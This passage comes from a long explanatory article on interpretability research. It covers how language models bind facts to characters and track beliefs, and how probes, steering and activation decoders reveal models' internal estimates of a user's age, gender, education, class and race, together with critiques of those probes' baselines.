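If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would still be "Cairo". In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near that position, so the model most easily confuses someone in the middle of a list with their neighbours in the text, whether or not they have anything in common.

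The lexical and reflexive signals are more precise. The lexical signal is most important when the answer comes at the end of its group, as "Rome" does for the question "Where does Bob live?" Attention can copy "Bob" to "Rome" because "Bob" comes first. For "Who lives in Rome?", the vector at "Bob" can't include a city that comes later, so the model relies more on the reflexive signal, a pointer to the answer that it has already worked out from the city.

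Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula that gives each group i the score

Yᵢ = P·N(i; p, σ²) + L·[i = l] + R·[i = r],

where p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals. P, L and R are their strengths, and L and R also depend on where in the list those groups are. The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ also varies with position. Suppose the positional signal indicates Carol's group and the other two indicate Bob's. Carol and her neighbours then all get some points from the bell curve, but only Bob gets the points from L and R. In one two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse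 than giving every group the same probability.

When the researchers added filler sentences, up to a total of 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal also weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs of entities and tasks a model can keep track of. They listed entities with a one-word task for each, added distracting text and asked for one entity's task. They defined a model's limit as the number of pairs at which its accuracy falls halfway from its level with one pair to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the limit ranged from 3 to at least 24, the most they could test. Bigger models didn't always have higher limits. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters had limits of 3 to 6,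 while Qwen2.5-7B had a limit of 16. These models are all small by current standards, and the task involved no people, but a text with a dozen characters could exceed the limits of many of them.

### Facts that move to the next sentence

The text might also give Bob's job and birthplace. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes activations organised like a table, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. Here too, a number identifies Bob. If he is entity 2, his birthplace might be in cell (2, 1) and his job in cell (2, 2). The paper reports that a probe can read both indices, and that adding a fixed vector converts the table for one text into the table for another.

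Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that the same fact about a person can have different representations in different parts of a text. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes to read every character's trait at the end of each sentence. In sentences about Bob, the probes could read both his trait and that of Alice, the character described just before him. The two traits lay along mostly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. When the text moves on to Carol, her trait occupies the current-entity slot and Bob's moves to the prior-entity slot. The direction for "the current person is tall" therefore applies to whoever the text is describing. The same slots appeared when the user and the assistant described themselves, so neither had a special slot.

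Copying activations between texts showed that the model used the two slots for different purposes. Changing the information about Alice in Bob's sentence affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but not to "Who is the tall character?" To answer the second question, the model used only the information in Alice's own sentence, even though a probe could read her height from Bob's sentence too.

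This limitation may explain why many models have trouble with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here a model probably has to connect both people with "food" at the same position. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on these sentences, although most of the tested models were almost perfect when each statement had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both recent at the time, succeeded much more consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine how these two models did it, so the slot account may not fully apply to the strongest models.

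### What Alice believes about Bob

Facts about a person can also change within a text. If the text adds that Bob has moved to Madrid, the model has to replace Rome with Madrid as his home. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on binding information and uses the updated version when a question requires it. If Alice hasn't heard about the move, the model also has to keep Rome as the city where she thinks Bob lives.

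Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a language model represents different agents' beliefs separately. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed the story with a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true according to an all-seeing observer, and another predicted whether it was true according to Noor. Many heads encoded the observer's view accurately. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's view, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

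To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues steered the heads in the direction for statements that the main character believes but the observer does not. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on questions about characters with false beliefs, and fell from 95 to 85 per cent on questions about characters with true beliefs. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false beliefs also rose, from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories it answered correctly in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering may mostly have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to attribute a false belief, whatever the character had seen.

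This early result doesn't establish that the model represents Noor's beliefs as hers. Each story had one main character, so the heads could encode the beliefs of "the main character", whoever that is. Prakash and colleagues object that decoding and steering beliefs doesn't explain how a model works out what someone believes. They also cite later research on whether belief representations stay the same when the prompt's wording changes or the model gets more training. They cite a proposal to count an internal state as belief-like only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

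In Prakash and colleagues' own stories, the question can be about either of two characters, so they better test whether the model keeps two people's beliefs apart. In the basic version, neither character knows what the other did, and the model should answer "unknown" when asked what one believes about the other's container. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he should know what her container holds. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another tag for this relation and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla. They took the activations at the sentence about who can see whom from a story in which the character could see, and copied them into one in which the character couldn't. In layers 10 to 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. After that, they had to copy the activations at the question as well, as one would expect if the model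 had by then made an address and a pointer that needed to match. The retrieved information seems to be Carla's ordering tag, though they couldn't be certain with only two characters. If so, the model represents whom Bob can see by that person's place in the story.

### Two Bobs, or one Bob with two names

Suppose the text reads "Bob the plumber lives in Rome. Bob the teacher lives in Oslo." Ordering tags could distinguish the two men, but a lexical signal based on the name "Bob" would match both. A question about one of them would have to include his job, and the model would have to connect that job with the right tag. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a different name for everyone in a text, so their experiments don't show which signal would have more influence here.

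Models' answers suggest that they sometimes mix up people who share a name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people or things with the same name, such as several men called Michael Jordan, and asked questions like where Michael Jordan was educated. Leading models at the time often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people. The test measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the models failed to tell the men apart or told them apart and then retrieved facts about the wrong one.

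In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) collected sentences that mention real people, places and organisations. They then measured whether the activation vectors for each one form a separate cluster in each of five models. For names that several entities share, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect separation. In Llama-2 7B, the vectors for the country of Georgia and the American state were mixed at first but clearly separate by layer 8.

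Models did somewhat worse when one entity had several names, scoring between 0.66 and 0.8. Names that looked very different were the hardest, and Llama-2 7B scored 0.5 on a case like Saski Baskonia, a basketball team also known as Taugrés. The researchers had reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to separate entities as well as possible, so the separation may be less clear in the full activations. The method doesn't explain the whole result, though, because ordinary word vectors processed the same way did much worse.

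These entities were real, and the models could use stored facts to recognise them. A model has no such facts about either Bob, so it can distinguish them only by what the text says. It must also rely on the text when one sentence calls a character "Bob" and another calls him "Alice's brother". The model might give each description its own tag and fail to combine the facts, or it might treat both as the same person. The experiments on ordering tags used a single name for each character, so they don't show which happens.

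### A place in the text

The evidence suggests that tags identify a place in a text rather than a person. If the sentences about Alice and Bob were swapped, Bob would have the tag for the first person, and in another text that tag would belong to someone else. While the model processes the text, Bob is distinguished by the combination of his tag, his name and the facts about him. This is often enough to answer questions. The tags work as pointers in that later layers use them to find information, but they can point only to something in the current text.

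Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested what happens when a pointer refers to a word that is missing from the original text. For example, the text they copy the vector from might say that Bob lives in Lima, while the original text never mentions Lima. When they copied the vector just before the model retrieved the answer, the model did not produce the missing word. When they copied it one layer later, after retrieval, it did. The earlier vector had contained only a pointer to the word in the other text.

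As Feng and Steinhardt point out, a model stores these connections in its activations, not its weights. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so once the text and its activations are gone, the model keeps its general ability to assign tags but nothing about Bob. Some chat applications save notes and insert them into later conversations. The model then has to connect Bob with Rome again from the notes, and which tag he gets depends on where the notes mention him.

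## Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and class

The texts about Alice and Bob state every fact the model needs, but users seldom describe themselves so plainly. When Joan Tarrant asks for help with the letter about her roof, the only clue to her age may be a mention of her pension. A chat model that adapts its answers to her age has to infer it from such clues. Most research on user models has looked for broad attributes such as age, partly because researchers can label thousands of conversations by age group.

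Viegas (2024) described a chatbot conversation in which something in the system appeared to "flip" when a dress was mentioned, which made her wonder whether it had an internal model of the user's gender. In the same talk, she connected user models with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Viegas and Martin Wattenberg led the Harvard group in which Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and others carried out a study whose approach later research followed. The study, published in 2024, used Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chat model that is now several generations old.

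### Role-played users

Few real conversations come with reliable information about the user. The Harvard team therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations in which one side played a user with a given attribute. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a critique of several well-known probing studies, counts between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute in the released data. The categories were broad:

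- For age, they were child, adolescent, adult and older adult.
- For gender, they were female and male.
- For education, they were some education, high school, and college or more.
- For socioeconomic status, they were lower, middle and upper.

According to the project's web page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the team originally included non-binary users but dropped the category after finding problems in the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, such as a conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The data has a more general limitation, which is that each label records the instruction given to the role-playing model. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat portray older or wealthy people. If those portrayals rely on stereotypes, Joan's talk of gears and wheel bearings might count as evidence that she is a man.

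The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream. For each category k, a linear probe calculates a score

sₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ,

where x is the activation vector, wₖ is a vector of learned weights and bₖ is a learned number. The category with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The weight vector also defines a direction, since moving x along wₖ raises the score for category k.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe, which use different activations as x. Reading probes use the activations after an added prompt that asks the model about the user. On conversations held out from training, they identified the right category 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Control probes use the activations at the end of the user's own message and were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time. The researchers used the control probes for steering because the reading probes, though more accurate,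 were less effective at controlling the model's answers.

The added prompt makes the reading scores harder to interpret, because a question about the user could lead the model to make an inference that it would not have made while writing a letter to Joan's landlord. The control probes avoid this problem, although their scores are a little lower.

A probe that reads only the end of a message can also miss inferences the model made earlier in it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined conversations in which a user shared a fact about themselves and asked for the infobox of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The infobox made the model state attributes such as gender, occupation and religion, and the researchers traced the neurons that contributed to each one. They found that the model's inferences were not stored at any fixed token position. For example,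 the model may infer Joan's age at "pension" without carrying the result to the end of her message.

### Steering the user model

The Harvard team steered Llama-2-Chat with the control probes' weight vectors. In the simplest case, this replaces x with

x′ = x + N·w,

where N sets the strength. Substituting x′ into the formula for the score gives

w · x′ + b = s + N·|w|²,

where |w| is the length of w. With an invented weight vector of length 2, steering at N = 3 raises the score by 12. The probe will therefore always register a change in the intended direction, even if the rest of the model ignores it. Only the model's answers can show whether the change matters.

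When the researchers steered Llama-2-Chat towards upper socioeconomic status, it recommended more expensive apartments in New York and more expensive cars, and prices rose further as they increased N. When they steered it towards a male user, it recommended more masculine clothing. The gradual rise in prices suggests that the vector did more than disrupt the model, since disruption alone would be unlikely to raise prices steadily.

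### What users thought of the dashboard

The team then built TalkTuner, a chat interface with a dashboard that shows users what the probes infer about them. The probes update their confidence in each category after each turn. Users can also turn on a control that strengthens a category, such as "male", and regenerate the last answer to see what changes.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. The probes became more accurate as the conversations went on, and after six turns they correctly classified users' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Eight participants said they were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. Seven felt that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Eleven enjoyed using the dashboard and wanted to use it again.

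Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when the dashboard described them accurately. But the dashboard also helped them notice stereotyped behaviour, such as shorter and less detailed answers for users the system classified as women, which often reduced their trust. Some raised concerns about the controls, and one said that having to mark oneself as low in socioeconomic status could be "a little bit discomforting."

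The 78 per cent figure needs a baseline. If most participants were adults with degrees, a program that always guessed "adult" and "college or more" would get many of these answers right. With only nineteen participants, a few unusual ones could also change the average noticeably.

A replication by an independent author shows why the dashboard's confidence figures can mislead. *What gives you away how LLMs form opinions of you* applies the same kind of gender probe to another model. A neutral message gave a probability of 0.94 that the user was male. Adding "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. The probe converts its score s into a probability with

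p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

so the three probabilities correspond to scores of about 2.75, 5.5 and 0. The two phrases moved the score by the same amount in opposite directions, but they started from a point well on the male side. A woman who had just called herself a mum would see a dashboard divided evenly between male and female.

The Harvard team reportedly found the same asymmetry in a different model, even in longer conversations. These models may represent users as male by default, unless the conversation indicates otherwise. But the asymmetry could also come from the learned number b in the probe. Every role-played user had an assigned gender, so the training data did little to determine where a message without gender cues should fall.

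### The same attributes in several models

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the group's research to several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found linear directions for the same four attributes in all of them. They described the research as causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through something in between. In this case, they tested whether a user's attributes affect a model's answers through its internal representation of the user.

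They measured the two parts of this path separately. To measure how the conversation affected the representation, they used probes and removed individual words from the user's messages to see which ones changed the probe's prediction most. To measure how the representation affected the answer, they steered the models on 120 user requests. In the reported results, steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt.

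This match considerably strengthens the case that the direction has something to do with how the model uses information about the user. If steering towards "older adult" had simply made an assistant write about retirement homes, its answers would probably have differed from those it gives when a user says "I am an older adult." The match doesn't establish that stating an attribute and steering towards it affect the answer through the same internal process, because different processes can lead to similar recommendations.

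Chen and colleagues also tested a gender probe, trained only on role-played conversations, on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. It was right 89.5 per cent of the time, so it must have learned more than the habits of the two role-playing models. The result doesn't show how much of this accuracy came from the model's processing and how much came from differences in the words that men and women use on Reddit.

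### What the words alone reveal

An accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the network has inferred anything about the user, because even a program that only counts words can predict a user's age from a word such as "pension". Garg, an independent researcher, argues in a critique published as a preprint in October 2026 that a probe score has no fixed meaning until we know how well simpler information predicts the same thing.

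He compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a restricted set of information O, such as the counts of words in a conversation. For a numerical target T, such as a user's age in years, it is

F = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where Var(T) is how much T varies in the data, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much variation remains on average once O is known. If word counts reduced the variance in age from 100 to 40, the floor would be 0.6. The ceiling C is the same quantity calculated from the full input. The headroom, C − F, is how much the full input could add. For attributes with categories, Garg replaces this measure with accuracy.

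If R is the probe's score, the normalised score is

U = (R − F) / (C − F).

One of Garg's examples is about named people. Earlier researchers had trained probes on Llama-2-70B to predict dates associated with historical figures from their names, and reached a score of 0.83. Short sequences of letters in the names already gave a floor of 0.60, presumably because naming customs differ between periods and places. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling, so he set it to 1, the highest possible value. The normalised score is therefore

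U = (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.58.

Using the activations, the probe thus explained more than half of what the spelling left unexplained. The true figure could be higher if the best achievable score is below 1, or lower if a better spelling-based predictor is possible.

The ceiling matters when comparing probe scores across different sets of conversations. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for a quantity the task required. On noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the models recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The lower score alone therefore didn't show that the representation had failed. Similarly, TalkTuner's probes may be less accurate with real participants only because people reveal less in a few turns than role-playing models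 do.

### Floors for the Harvard probes

For the user attributes, Garg trained classifiers on the released conversations without using a language model. They received only single words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of two to four characters, weighted so that very common ones counted less. On new conversations, they did almost exactly as well as the published probes:

| Attribute | Most common category | Floor from wording (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
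|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for the floor, and every control probe scores below the floor. For age, the reading probe's accuracy is 0.98, compared with 0.25 for guessing, but counting words and letters also gives 0.98. The normalised score, U, isn't much use here because the floor is so close to the ceiling. With a floor of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1, a one-percentage-point change in the probe's accuracy changes U by 0.5. Garg therefore compares the raw scores.

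The classifier did about as well when it received only the user's turns, with scores from 0.91 to 0.98. The role-played users' own messages therefore contained enough information to classify them, and the classifier did not depend on responses that reflected the assistant's guesses about the user.

Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its baseline score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. He concludes that the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays users, which doesn't carry over to another model.

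That explanation works better for some attributes than for others. When the classifier was trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations, it scored 0.93 for age, 0.97 for socioeconomic status and 0.77 for gender. Training it on GPT-3.5 conversations instead lowered the score by five points for age and seven for status, but only one for gender. Most of the difference for gender seems to come from weaker cues in Llama-2-Chat's conversations. The published probes were trained on conversations from both models, so their scores can't be compared with the classifier's lower scores after training on GPT-3.5 conversations. A probe might or might not transfer better than the word classifier.

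Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat. The role-playing models were instructed to portray users with particular attributes, so the conversations reveal those attributes by design. A probe could therefore be accurate whether the model inferred the user's age or merely preserved the relevant words.

In one sense, a word counter is a hard baseline for a probe to beat, because a network's activations can't contain more information about a user than the conversation and the network's training supply. The network can add background knowledge and useful processing. If Joan mentions that she saw decimal coins arrive in Britain as a small child, a model with some historical knowledge could work out her approximate age. A word counter could do this only if its training conversations had linked decimal coins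 with older users. Better tests would use conversations in which the attribute can be inferred this way but no familiar word reveals it.

### Better tests of probe accuracy

Garg's analysis of another study provides a more convincing result. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier based only on wording scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a good probe score on those statements meant little. But when the probes and the wording classifier were trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Whatever the probes had learned about truth from the number comparisons also worked on statements with different telltale words.

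The Reddit test by Chen and colleagues has a similar design, because it applied a probe trained on role-played chats to comments by real people. The test lacks a baseline, which a word classifier trained on the same chats could provide. If that classifier scored 0.77 on the Reddit comments, the probe's 0.895 would be good evidence that the model's activations add something beyond the words themselves. If it scored 0.89, the test would show little beyond the fact that common words carry over from the chats to the comments.

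Other studies have included baselines of this kind from the start. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), which examines models' impressions of users' traits, compares its probes with classifiers that count up to 10,000 different words. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies whether models represent the authorship of a text, compares its probes with four baselines. These use character sequences, word sequences, 14 simple statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the model's token vectors before any layer has processed them. When the study tests a probe on texts from one source group, it excludes all of that group's texts from training so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising the source.

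The last of these baselines is useful because a language model's word vectors capture some similarities in meaning before the model processes a sentence. For example, the vectors for "pension" and "retirement" may already be similar. A probe that beats word counts but not the average of these vectors could be using similarities between words, rather than anything the model has inferred about the person who wrote them.

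Real conversations are a harder test than role-play because most people don't write to display their demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes beat simple guessing on real conversations in some of the later layers.

### What steering adds

Steering Llama-2-Chat's representation of a user's socioeconomic status can make it recommend a more expensive flat. Garg's critique doesn't undermine the steering results, even if we disregard every probe accuracy from the original study. His floor is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts socioeconomic status by counting words, so it measures only how much the text reveals about the user, and he says that his method does not test whether the model uses this information to produce its answers.

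The "upper class" direction might represent the user's wealth or expensive things in general. Either would lead to higher prices when a user asks about cars. A better test would ask about something that depends on the user's wealth but doesn't involve expensive things, such as which public benefits the user qualifies for. If steering towards upper status made the assistant mention fewer benefits, but didn't make it recommend luxury goods when the user was shopping for someone else, that would be much stronger evidence that the direction represents the user.

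*Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* tests something closer to this in an informal experiment with Llama-3.2 3B. The experiment used the Harvard conversations and gave the model two tasks. In one, the model had to state the user's age group. In the other, it had to use its information about the user for an arbitrary purpose, including the correct random string in its answer. Although a probe could read age well, the model tended to answer "child" when asked directly. Steering towards the user's true age group in layer 20 raised accuracy on both tasks, and steering away from it lowered accuracy.

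The random strings have no obvious connection with toys, pensions or an age-appropriate tone, so the direction must affect more than the style of the answer. But steering might draw the model's attention to the matching age group in its instructions, so the direction could represent the idea of old age rather than this user's age. Either way, the poor answers without steering show that the model didn't fully use information that a probe could easily extract.

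Ordinary conversations may also change the activations less than steering does. Suppose that when Joan mentions her pension, the model's activations move one unit along the "older adult" direction, but the assistant's advice changes only after eight units. Steering along that direction could then change the answer, but the direction would have little effect in Joan's actual conversation. The assistant might still give her different advice, because later layers could use the word "pension" directly from her message.

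Chen and colleagues found that conversations change the representation and that changing the representation alters the answers, but Joan's age could still affect the answers mostly through something other than this representation. To test the whole path, researchers could take two conversations that differ only in whether they suggest an older or a younger user, and record how the answers differ. They would then swap only the activation along the age direction between the two conversations, without amplifying it. If the direction carries the effect, the swap should reverse most of the difference between the answers. If the answers barely change, the model must be using something else.

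*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows why such tests are necessary even for representations that beat a wording-based baseline. Robbani gave Mistral-7B prompts describing members of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. He then compared the distances between the groups' vectors inside the model with how differently the groups had answered Pew Research Center surveys.

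In the best attention heads, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of up to 0.63, where 1 would mean that they ranked all pairs of groups in the same order. In one head, the distances still correlated after Robbani accounted for the similarity of the words that described the groups, and the result was clear for five of the six kinds of group he tested. The model's activations therefore seemed to reflect fairly accurately which groups hold similar opinions, beyond what the labels suggested.

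Even so, replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. The clearest causal effect Robbani found was also for a kind of group that the model represented poorly. The activations contained information that the text didn't obviously supply, but the model made little use of it. In the Harvard study, by contrast, steering changed the model's answers even though probe scores did no better than the text. Robbani's prompts stated each identity outright, however, and answering a survey as a member of a group is a different task from advising a user.

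Taken alone, the steering evidence supports a fairly strong claim about control. In every model Chen and colleagues tested, researchers could change how the assistant answered by steering along directions related to four user attributes, much as they could by stating the attribute. The evidence gives weaker support to the claim that these directions normally carry the model's own inferences about its users. The match with stated attributes and the random-string experiment both support that claim, but neither compares steering with the changes an ordinary conversation produces.

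Even perfectly accurate probes for these four attributes could not tell each user apart from all the others. Four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status give only 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Among a million users, each combination would contain almost 14,000 people on average. The probes' confidence scores could divide users more finely, but the same user's scores would change when she mentioned, for example, her pension.

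## User models extracted from ordinary conversations

The language models that wrote the Harvard team's training conversations portrayed users largely through stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object that this makes it impossible to isolate how stereotypes affect a user model. They wrote conversations in which a user's stated identity and stereotyped interests vary separately. Two later studies also changed the target, trying to extract whatever a model infers about a user, right or wrong. Both made some use of real conversations between people and chatbots.

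### Miso soup and clothing design

Neplenbroek and colleagues used templates to build 14,000 conversations, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Each opens with an introduction that either says which group the user belongs to or gives no such information. In six further rounds, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these items are neutral, such as bread, while others are stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup, beer or clothing design. The team took most of the 404 stereotyped items from social science articles. The conversations are no more natural than role-play, but the researchers knew exactly which cues each one contained.

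They tested chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each model they trained linear probes on the introductions alone, with an extra category for introductions that gave no information. Later in the conversation they inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probe to the activations. As another measure, they checked which group's name had the highest probability of coming after those words.

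The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe assigned the user to the stereotyped group after six rounds. None of these users had stated an identity. The number before each arrow comes from conversations about neutral topics, and the number after it from stereotyped ones.

| Group that the topics suggest | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0 → 24.6 | 0 → 0 |
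| Hispanic | 0 → 89.0 | 0 → 53.8 | 0 → 5.4 |
| Female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Male | 60.6 → 71.9 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 10.5 |

When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the group that the topics suggested. Other requests were indirect, such as one for a story about the user attending a festival from their culture. Llama mentioned Hispanic people and no other group in 34.3 per cent of its answers to these requests after stereotypically Hispanic topics, and in none after neutral topics.

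These results could reflect the topic of the conversation as much as the user. A probe that has learned to recognise "I am an Asian person" might respond to anything related to Asia, including miso soup that someone is cooking for a guest. Conversations about another person's tastes would separate the two explanations, but the study has none. The measures also sometimes disagree. In OLMo, the probe never classified a user with stereotypically female interests as a woman, yet the share of conversations in which "female" was the model's most probable word rose from 16.4 to 74.4 per cent.

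### When interests conflict with a stated identity

In other conversations, the user states one identity and then discusses topics that suggest another. When men told Gemma about stereotypically female interests, the probe still classified them as men in 55.8 per cent of conversations, but as women in 41.4 per cent. With neutral topics, it had classified almost all of them as men. When Black users discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics with Gemma, the probe classified 74.2 per cent of them as Hispanic and only 23.9 per cent as Black. Llama's probe still matched the stated race in 99.2 per cent of conversations of the same kind, but it classified 38.6 per cent of women with stereotypically male interests as men.

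Once a man has said that he is a man, his interest in clothing design is no evidence against it, though it may be reasonable to guess a user's gender from hobbies when there is nothing else to go on. A representation of this particular user would keep the stated fact and add the hobby. Gemma's activations behave more like a running tally of cues, in which six rounds of hobbies can outweigh what the user has said about his gender.

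Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct this by steering, adding the probe's weights for the stated group to ten of the later layers, much as the Harvard team had done. For men with stereotypically female interests, Gemma then gave the stated gender the highest probability in every conversation, up from 51.2 per cent of them. The share of its answers to indirect questions that mentioned only the stated gender rose from 46.4 to 81.4 per cent. Too much steering ruined the text, and in one example a story about the user's hobby broke down into repetitions about a "successful son".

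When users had stated their group, the researchers knew which direction to steer in. When users hadn't, the researchers steered towards the "no information" category instead, and this mostly failed. Llama's mentions of the group suggested by the topics even rose, from 34.3 to 42.0 per cent for Hispanic topics. The probe had learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hi, can I ask you some questions?" Adding that direction may make the activations look more like those after a bare greeting, but it doesn't remove what the user has since said about food.

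### What a model's answers reveal about its user

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro, as if the user were French. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce call this a revealed belief and train a decoder to predict such beliefs from a model's activations.

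To find the revealed belief after a conversation x, they add a question whose answer depends on the attribute. For nationality, it might be where to renew a driving licence. Another language model judges which nationality the answer assumed, and the researchers average its judgments over several answers. If h(x) stands for the activations and Â for a method of reading the attribute from them, they require that

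Â(h(x)) = A_revealed(x)

as often as possible. They also require control. If an intervention changes the activations so that Â gives "male" instead of "female", the model's later answers should start to assume a male user.

The researchers prepared three collections of text. The largest, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes and pairs a sentence about the user with a question whose answer should depend on it. For example, the model reads that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The researchers kept only the pairs for which the model's answer matched the description, which left 78,964 for Llama-3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70B version. SelfDescribe contains first-person descriptions that other language models wrote to suggest a gender, country, occupation or religion without stating it, such as one by a user who can't start the day without a bowl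 of kimchi stew.

The remaining collection, PRISM, consists of real conversations by people who had also filled in a demographic survey. The researchers found it hard to establish revealed beliefs there. When they asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. Only requests for a Wikipedia infobox or an obituary worked well enough, and only for gender in the 8B model. If the obvious requests mostly produce a default answer, the model may not have formed much of a belief about many of these users.

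### A decoder that answers questions about the user

The decoder follows a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in *LatentQA* (2024) for answering open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language. They compare it to training a model to answer questions about images, with activations in place of the image. In the Transluce version, the decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input begins with a row of question marks, where the researchers insert activations recorded from the original model. A plain-text question follows, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. Fine-tuning on SynthSys teaches the copy to answer such questions.

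During training, the decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it could not read the sentence that described the user. The researchers also left six attributes out of training, including gender, age group and marital status, to test whether the decoder could handle new ones.

Choi and colleagues found that asking the model directly about a user often works well, especially with multiple-choice questions, but works less well for gender, which models may avoid stating. On PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model matched users' stated gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for direct questions. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. This is a good reason to train on what a model infers about its users instead of their real attributes.

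For the 70B model, the decoder matched users' stated gender 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for direct questions with free answers and 6 per cent for multiple choice. But if the users were about evenly divided between men and women, always guessing the same gender would match or beat the decoder. The comparison therefore shows that direct questions failed, but it is weak evidence of how well the decoder worked.

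The study also lacks a baseline like the one Garg calculated for the Harvard probes. The decoder is a language model, so it might itself infer the user's country from traces of the word "kimchi" in the activations. Because it began as a copy of the model under study, it would tend to make the same guesses from the same traces. A fair baseline would be another copy, trained in the same way but given the conversation's text instead of activations. If that copy predicted the revealed beliefs equally well, the decoder's accuracy would not be evidence that the original model had formed a belief before anyone asked.

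### The decoder under causal edits

Tests of control partly address this problem. Choi and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the original model's activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give a new answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They then put the adjusted activations back into the original model and let it continue.

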